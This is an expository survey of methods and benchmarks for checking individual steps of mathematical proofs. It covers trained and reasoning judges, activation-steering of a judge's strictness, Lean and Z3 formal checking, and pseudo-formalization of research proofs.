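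| Judge | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.3 |

These scores are good, given that blind guessing gives 50. They also show that ProcessBench is now a poor guide to performance on harder work. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on PRM800K averages 83.0 on ProcessBench, level with the commercial models, but only 57.0 on IMO-GradingBench.

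Scores for whole proofs have two weaknesses as evidence of how well a judge assesses individual steps. A judge that rejects a flawed proof is scored as correct even if the step it marks as wrong is sound. On IMO-GradingBench, a proof that lost marks for only a small omission also counts as flawed, so some of the false acceptances may concern minor gaps.

Small differences between strong judges mean little here. Pandit and colleagues reported 89.7 for GPT-5 on the same Hard2Verify measure in 2025, higher than any of the 2026 results. But their percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct, so misjudging one correct solution lowers a judge's score by 1.2 points. The two teams also used different prompts and limits on reasoning length.

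### The 26 proofs that every commercial model mislabels

In their original runs, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. Each model mislabelled between 20% and 28% of the proofs, so if their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one proof to be mislabelled by all four. Either the models share a weakness or something is wrong with the benchmark's labels.

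The four may share a weakness, since three are Claude models and Claude models also wrote the proofs. But labeling errors look like the bigger problem. Claude Opus 5's audit suggests that about 43% of the first errors marked in LeanPRM's two largest error classes are sound steps. If those classes make up about half of the benchmark's 100 flawed proofs, as they do in the whole dataset, about 22 proofs have their first error marked on a sound step, which is enough to account for most of the 26.

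In both published examples, the labels appear to follow the checker's conventions. In the proof about 1,985 numbers, the label marks a sound induction as the first error, and in the unfinished proof that ends by defining $S$, it marks the definition. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the other cases they looked at also follow these conventions. Their longer-trained judge matches the label exactly on 29.5% of the 26 proofs, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model, as one would expect if the trained judge had learned the conventions.

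This evidence isn't conclusive because Opus 5, which carried out the audit, is also one of the four models whose verdicts are in dispute. People would have to check the proofs to settle the dispute. Hard2Verify's annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution, so at that rate one person could grade all 26 proofs in about 39 hours.

### Strictness as a setting

A reasoning judge's strictness, its overall tendency to accept or reject, corresponds to the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues found that they could adjust strictness from inside the model. When Qwen3-8B checks a solution, it usually writes one paragraph about each step. The team noticed that these paragraphs often just justified a verdict. For example, when the model passed a wrong calculation, it repeated the wrong figures instead of recalculating. The team suspected that the verdict on a step was already determined before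 the model wrote the paragraph.

To test this, they had the model check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it found the error on some attempts and missed it on others. They then recorded the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) at the line break just before the paragraph on the wrong step. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for strictness:

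$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{error found}} - \bar{h}_{\text{error missed}}$$

Adding a multiple of $d_{\text{strict}}$ at every paragraph break made the judge stricter. With the best setting, the judge passed 33% fewer flawed solutions as fully correct on ProcessBench's MATH subset. A second direction, built in the same way from correct solutions, reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%. Each adjustment tended to make the opposite mistake more common, as moving a cut-off does.

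The team got better results by deciding separately for each solution whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient. A small additional network takes the judge's internal state and estimates whether the solution is correct. A low estimate makes the judge stricter, and a high one makes it more lenient. With FARE-20B, a judge fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples, this raised the share of flawed Hard2Verify solutions in which the judge found the first error from 28.5% to 37.3%. The share of correct solutions it accepted also rose, from 76.2% to 81.0%, though that is a difference of only two solutions. A uniform change in strictness would normally raise one of these rates and lower the other. That both rose suggests that the judge's internal state contains information about correctness that its verdicts don't fully reflect.

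This matters for kinds of reasoning the judge was not trained on, because a judge that is too lenient on them may still be able to detect the flaw. However, Zhou and colleagues took their examples from a large set of mathematics solutions and did not sort them by kind of reasoning, so the improvement may come mostly from familiar errors.

### Correct but unconventional steps

A judge that is too strict should be most likely to reject valid steps when they look unusual. Zhou and colleagues give examples of correct steps that Qwen3-8B rejected over wording. In one, the solution multiplies a rectangle's length of 4 yards by its width of 5 yards to get the area. The judge objected that the diagram doesn't show which side is the length, which makes no difference to the area. This shows that surface features can cause false rejections, but the study doesn't compare conventional steps with unconventional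 ones.

Other evidence is indirect and mixed. Qwen3-8B rejects correct solutions more often on harder ProcessBench subsets, as would be expected if unusual steps made it more likely to reject a solution, but the labels on those subsets are also less certain. Results on PRMBench's alternative correct solutions are inconclusive too, because the Qwen judge that accepted nearly all of them also accepts most wrong steps.

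Some training labels would directly encourage such rejections. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label steps and instructed it to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A correct step that depends on an obscure theorem could be marked as bad under this rule. A fair test would pair a standard correct solution with an unusual correct solution of similar length to the same problem, and compare how often a judge rejects each kind.

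### Other subjects

VersaPRM mainly tests whether judges trained on mathematics work in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues had a small Llama model write solutions to about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They compared a plain vote, which takes the most common answer among 16 solutions, with a weighted vote, in which each solution counts in proportion to the lowest score a judge gave any of its steps. The table shows the plain vote's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, from weighting it.

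| Subject | Plain vote | Change with Math-Shepherd | Change with Qwen mathematics judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each question accounts for about 0.7 points, so the Qwen judge's gains in the last three subjects amount to less than one question each. The judges helped in subjects where solutions involve calculation, but hardly at all in the others.

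The team built a broader judge, VersaPRM, by taking one trained on PRM800K and training it further on 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. A larger Llama model, which was given the right answers, labelled the solutions. VersaPRM raised accuracy in law by 7.9 points over the plain vote, compared with 1.3 for the Qwen mathematics judge. It achieved this despite noisy labels; the team checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% had the right label.

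The team also trained two judges on equal amounts of this data, one on only the mathematics questions and one on a random mixture of subjects. The judge trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. This is a useful comparison for transfer because both judges were trained on the same question format and the same number of labels, so neither factor alone can explain the advantage.

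However, it doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. A step in a law answer may be wrong because it cites a rule that doesn't exist, and a judge can't detect that by checking inferences alone. One comparison suggests that knowledge matters. After the same multi-subject training, a judge built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than one built on a general Llama model.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared step judges with judges that assess only the whole solution, using the same 14 subjects. They trained a scoring version and a reasoning version of each from the same base models. In mathematics, the scoring step judge beat the scoring whole-solution judge. Across the 14 subjects, the two scoring judges did about equally well, the reasoning step judge did worse, and the reasoning whole-solution judge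 did best overall.

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons. One is length. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a step judge's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is at least

$$(\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

for a solution of $T$ steps, where $\sigma^2$ reflects the size of its error on each step and $\gamma$ limits how far those errors cancel out. For a judge of whole solutions, they derive an upper limit that doesn't depend on $T$. But that theorem takes as a premise that the random part of the judge's error doesn't grow with length, so the contrast is partly built in. Their data supports the claim better for one type of step judge than for the other. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the judge's advantage over a plain vote is −0.61 for the reasoning step judge and −0.06 for the scoring one.

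The other reason is that the labels were noisy and the team used them to filter the training data for the reasoning judges. A language model wrote analyses of the solutions, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. For a step judge, every verdict up to the first error had to match, which happens less often in a long solution. The reasoning step judge therefore trained on unusually short solutions and then had to assess longer ones. Its advantage over a plain vote was smallest in the subjects where this mismatch was greatest, so its poor results may be due more to the filtering than to any general weakness of judging step by step.

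Lee and colleagues also found that step judges do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and they attribute this to solvers recovering from mistakes. These solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, the same share that Zheng and colleagues' annotators marked as flawed despite a right answer. In many of them, the solver may never have corrected the mistake. Lee and colleagues score judges on the final answer, so a step judge loses credit for rejecting a solution that contains an error.

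### Why difficulty is a poor stand-in for novelty

An easy problem can require a kind of step that is missing from a judge's training data. For example, 31 dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proof is easy to follow, but the training data of a judge trained only on algebra contains no labelled examples of colouring arguments.

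Harder problems test judges on more than new kinds of reasoning. The solutions are longer, so there are more opportunities for mistakes. In ProcessBench, 3% of flawed grade-school solutions have at least ten steps, compared with 34% on OlympiadBench. Zheng and colleagues also left weaker solvers out of the olympiad subsets, and Pandit and colleagues found that stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch. Proofs can also be terse. To check a step such as "Case 2 is similar", a judge must reconstruct an argument that the solver never wrote.

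The knowledge a judge needs also grows. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out. A judge that doesn't know the theorem can't tell whether the solver applied it properly, even if the judge has assessed thousands of other lemmas. If the judge passes the step, it may do so because it doesn't know the theorem, rather than because it fails to recognise that lemmas have conditions.

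Comparing steps within the same solution would remove some of these differences. If a judge catches false algebra but misses misapplied lemmas in the same proofs, the problem, the solver and the total length can't be the reason. Hard2Verify has labels for every step, so a researcher would only need to sort the steps by kind of reasoning. The comparison should use only the first error in each solution, since later steps may be wrong only because they build on it. That leaves at most 158 errors, which is enough to compare two broad kinds of reasoning but probably not six or seven.

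## Checking a new move by breaking it into familiar parts

A checker doesn't need labelled examples of a move if it can break the move into checks it already performs. Formal checkers do this completely, and several newer methods do it partly, using a language model to check the parts. The deletion test doesn't apply to formal checkers because they don't learn from labels, but it does apply to trained judges that work in a similar way.

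### How Lean handles a new lemma

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every inference in it follows fixed rules. The commands for splitting into cases or arguing by contradiction only help people and AI systems build proofs for the kernel to check. Other programs can check exported proofs independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). Users can add a new lemma by stating it and supplying a proof, and if the kernel accepts the proof, later proofs can use the lemma like any other. The kernel applies the same rules whether or not the lemma resembles any of the more than 270,000 theorems that Lean's users have formalized (Lean project slides, 2026).

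In the quartic example, the case split becomes the claim

$$(y-1)(y-3)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; y=1 \text{ or } y=3,$$

and the rest of the proof then has two goals, one for each case. Ruling out $y=1$ takes the lemma $\left|x+\frac{1}{x}\right|\ge 2$, and a proof can use that lemma only for a real $x$ that it has shown to be nonzero. If we delete the lemma, as in the damaged solution, the goal for $y=1$ stays open and Lean rejects the proof.

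Conditions that a prose solution can leave unstated therefore become goals that someone has to prove. For example, the proof of the false inequality assumed $a \ge b \ge c$ "without loss of generality". Lean's `wlog` command creates a goal to show that the other orderings reduce to this one, and here that goal has no proof. Lean also tracks temporary assumptions, which FoVer left out of its logic data because its labelling method couldn't track them.

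### Checking by refutation

Z3, which de Moura also created, can test a step by looking for a counterexample. It takes the premises, adds the negation of the conclusion, and searches for values that make all of them true. For the case split, it gets

$$(y-1)(y-3)=0, \qquad y \ne 1, \qquad y \ne 3.$$

No value of $y$ satisfies all three, so the step is valid. For the damaged step, "so $y=3$", it gets only $(y-1)(y-3)=0$ and $y\ne 3$. Both are satisfied by $y=1$, the case that the solution left out.

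But the verdict depends on which premises we supply. If we add that $y = x + \frac{1}{x}$ for some real $x$, the counterexample disappears, because $x+\frac{1}{x}=1$ has no real solution. Z3 would then pass the damaged step, because refutation tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and here it does, even though Z3 never showed why. Z3 can also fail to reach a verdict. According to Lean's slides, Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, since minor edits to the code could break them.

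Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, use refutation to train solvers on logic problems. Their method, PROOF-R1, requires the solver to state three things for each step: the conclusion, the earlier lines it uses, and the rule it applies. A step gets

- 0 if it is malformed
- 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow from the cited lines
- 0.3 if it follows but doesn't fit the stated rule, or makes no progress
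- 1 if it passes every check

On this scale, the damaged quartic step would get 0.1 if it cited only the factored equation. If it also cited the definition of $y$, it would probably get 0.3, because the conclusion would follow but no single rule would produce it.

Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the team compares each step with recent steps that used the same rule:

$$A = R - b_\rho$$

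Here $R$ is the step's score and $b_\rho$ is a running average of scores for rule $\rho$, kept within set limits. If steps average 0.9 for an easy rule and 0.4 for a hard one, a perfect step earns 0.1 for the easy rule and 0.6 for the hard one, so the solver gets more credit for succeeding at a harder kind of move. At training step 100, separate averages for each rule predicted scores with an error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a single overall average, so difficulty varies by rule.

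PROOF-R1 was also tested on the FOLIO benchmark, which includes problems that require rules about "all" and "some" that its training problems never used. After training, the pass rate for steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6% on the refutation check and from 38.9% to 59.7% on the stricter rule check. Accuracy on the final answers rose by only two points, to 90.9%. The design resembles the deletion test, but PROOF-R1 is a solver, and FOLIO proofs also contain many familiar steps. The team doesn't report pass rates for the new rules alone, so the familiar steps could account for much of the gain.

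### Puzzle steps as constraints

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler checker for logic-grid puzzles (working out who owns which pet, for example). The solver makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that contradicts it, and fills in whatever the accepted claims imply. In one version, the program also points the solver to the undecided cell with the fewest options left.

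This check is weaker than refutation because it tests only whether a claim is compatible with the deductions accepted so far. If Alice could have either the cat or the dog, either guess passes, and a wrong one goes undetected until it causes a contradiction. The format also can't express a case split. The solver can reason by cases, but it can submit only the conclusion, so the program doesn't check the argument.

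On 14 puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Haiku solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 12 with checking, and all 14 with checking and hints. On 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, its accuracy rose from 0% to 97% with checking and hints. The zeros may partly reflect answer formats, because another baseline, in which the model revised its own answer, solved four of the five hardest puzzles in the set of 14 but none of the four easiest, a pattern that is hard to explain by reasoning ability. In an ablation, accuracy reached 100% with hints alone and 72% with checking alone. SymStep's success therefore comes more from hints about where to look next than from catching the solver's bad steps.

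### The translation problem

Both methods avoid the hardest part of formal checking, which is translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language. PROOF-R1's problems come with their premises already in formal logic, and SymStep's claims follow a fixed template. The kernel can't check whether a translation is faithful, so a mistake there raises no error message. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel guarantees a proof of the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one.

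The second quartic from earlier, $x^4-7x^3+14x^2-7x+1=0$, shows how this can happen. A solver that drops the case $y=3$ finds only the roots $2\pm\sqrt{3}$. Suppose the translator writes the theorem as "if $x=2\pm\sqrt{3}$, then the equation holds". Lean will accept a proof, because both numbers are roots. But the problem asked for all the real roots, and two are missing. The faithful theorem is the converse, "if the equation holds, then $x=2\pm\sqrt{3}$", which is false. The combined system of translator and checker therefore accepts a wrong solution, even though the proof Lean checked is valid.

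The combined system can also reject sound steps. LeanPRM's audit suggested that Lean often did this because of how the model had coded the steps. In research mathematics, the definitions a proof needs may not exist in any formal library. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalizing such work can take experts months or years.

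AI is reducing that time. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a prose problem into Lean and looks for a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, says AxiomProver has in some cases solved an open research problem this way in about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

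Even so, AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can check it or formalize all of it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warned that some of the results without a formal proof may contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

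Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade an olympiad solution. At that pace, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take nearly 1,100 hours, and research papers are usually longer and harder. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this kind of limit a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify everything.

### Pseudo-formalization

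For proofs that nobody has formalized, Barkallah and colleagues keep the structure of a formal proof but leave the content in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them. The modules must not rely on each other in a loop, because that would make the argument circular. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct but confirming that their premises hold. In a final call, the model weighs the objections, since some will be trivial.

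In the quartic, the lemma would become a module with the premise "$x$ is real and nonzero". Any module that used it would have to show that $x$ meets both conditions, much as Lean requires. But the checker is still a language model, so it might miss cases where a module fails to do this.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem first shows that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. Later, it uses this result as if all the nonzero elements of $S$ had the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten proof puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the model caught the error.

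The team tested pseudo-formalization on Hard2Verify's expert-labelled olympiad proofs, using GPT-5.4 mini for every part of the method. For comparison, the same model checked each proof as a whole and marked the wrong steps. Each method ran eight times, and a step counted as flagged if any run marked it wrong. Both methods flagged about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

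Reducing false alarms matters because this scheme combines verdicts from many checks. Suppose a correct proof has 30 modules and the model wrongly objects to 1% of them. Eight runs make 240 checks, and if mistakes are independent, the chance of no objections is $0.99^{240}$, or about 9%. The final call weighs the objections partly to avoid rejecting a correct proof because of false ones.

Both methods used the same base model, so a stronger model can't explain the improvement. In the ablations, the rewritten proof gave better results than the original even when the model read it all at once. Checking each original step on its own did worse than the full method, with or without the rest of the solution as context. So the way the proof is divided matters, and the full method also makes the premises explicit. This fits Arkoudas and Batzoglou's finding that models often make inferences in a proof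 that they reject when shown them in isolation.

Research-level proofs remain difficult to check. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, pseudo-formalization and whole-proof reading both missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. A smaller test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of them and one run of whole-proof reading found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections were right. Extra runs barely helped whole-proof reading, so it probably doesn't find fewer errors only because it makes fewer model calls.

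Restructuring also cannot fix some of those errors. For example, one proof misdefined an object from operator algebras. To check a step like that, the model needs to know the definition or look it up, so the team gave it web search.

### Reasoning judges

A reasoning judge can break down a step more loosely, by writing out what the step claims and checking each part. Unlike RetrievalPRM, it doesn't need a labelled example of a similar step. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, give an example where the solution skips a case. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime whose digits, reversed, don't form a prime. The solution notes that 19 is prime but doesn't reverse it, then moves on and answers 23. The right answer is 19, because $91 = 7 \times 13$. Two scoring judges gave the faulty step 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM wrote that the solution had to test the primes in order, found that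 it hadn't tested 19, and gave the step 0.05.

Such a judge may need few labels. To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) had a large reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human labels, about 8,000 labels in total, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. For comparison, they trained a scoring judge from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in their copy of PRM800K.

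Trained on about 1% of the labels, ThinkPRM beat the scoring judge by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. It was also better at selecting answers outside mathematics. It led by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which is a difference of about seven questions and nine programs. On the physics questions, the scoring judge got much worse when it had 32 solutions to choose from.

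These last two results measure the accuracy of selected answers, which is weak evidence about how well a judge assesses steps. They are also hard to reconcile with the poor results of Lee and colleagues' reasoning step judge. Those poor results may be due to a training filter that favoured short solutions. ThinkPRM's data went through a similar filter, so larger tests outside mathematics would be useful.

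### Decomposition or a stronger model

R-PRM and GenPRM allow a closer look at what makes reasoning judges better. R-PRM used Llama 3.3 70B to write analyses of steps from PRM800K, kept those that agreed with the human labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on them. It then trained this judge to prefer its own analyses that reached the right verdict over those that didn't. The table compares the resulting judge's ProcessBench F1 with that of a scoring judge of the same size and model family, also trained on PRM800K.

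| Judge | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring judge | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, first stage | 77.2 | 71.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, second stage | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |

(R-PRM's own table gives the scoring judge an average of 58.5, but the four scores average 56.5, the figure in other papers.)

Shuaijie She and colleagues see the olympiad results as evidence of better generalization. But the first stage adds 8 or 9 points on every subset, including the grade-school one, so written analysis seems to help about equally on all of them. Part of R-PRM's lead also comes from averaging ten analyses per step, since its score falls to 62.8 with two.

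On PRMBench, R-PRM scores 66.8 and the scoring judge 58.3. Most of that gap may come from the scoring judge's cut-off. According to She and colleagues, the scoring judge would gain 8.2 points with its best cut-off instead of the standard 0.5, which would bring it to 66.5. R-PRM is convenient because it needs no such adjustment, but its higher score isn't evidence that it detects errors the scoring judge can't.

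In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most informative ablation. For each step, their judge writes an analysis and a short Python program to check it, then runs the program. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge without some of these parts. The scores are F1 on ProcessBench, and every version that writes an analysis or a program takes a majority vote over eight attempts.

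| What the judge writes before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, without running it | 64.2 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| An analysis in words | 78.8 |
| An analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

With a single attempt and no voting, the full version scores 75.2, so writing adds about 15 points over the version that writes nothing. Both versions trained on the same steps and labels, so labels alone can't explain the gain. In ThinkPRM's case, the base model can't explain it either.

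The analyses themselves might teach a small judge some mathematics, because a larger model wrote them in all three projects, and thousands of analyses contain much more information than yes-or-no labels. R-PRM's second stage partly controls for this, since it used only the judge's own analyses and the existing labels, and still added 5 points. ThinkPRM's 1,000 examples also seem too few to teach much mathematics. Training on them raised the F1 score of its smallest version by over 70 points, largely because the untrained model often got stuck in loops or gave no usable verdict.

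The strength of the underlying model still matters a lot. QwQ-32B, the model that wrote GenPRM's training analyses, scores 83.7 on ProcessBench with prompting alone, while the 32-billion-parameter version of GenPRM scores 77.6 with one attempt and 82.6 with eight. A strong reasoner can evidently judge steps well without training for the task, as long as its earlier training covered enough mathematics.

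None of these projects sorted steps by kind of move, but comparing two versions of ThinkPRM would come close to the deletion test. If a move makes up one step in 10,000, there is about a 45% chance that 8,000 labels include no example of it. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a version on 65,000 checks. At the same number of labels per check, that set would include about 50 examples. The two versions share a base model and an output format. If the larger set improved accuracy on rare moves no more than on common ones, labels for the rare moves would probably matter little.

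Such a test would have to measure the judge's verdicts, since a written analysis may not be a real check. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's paragraphs often just justified a verdict it seemed to have reached already. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong, which would be a particular problem for self-corrections. Running GenPRM's code gives the judge a result that it didn't write itself, and among the versions that write only code, seeing that result raises the score by 5 points.
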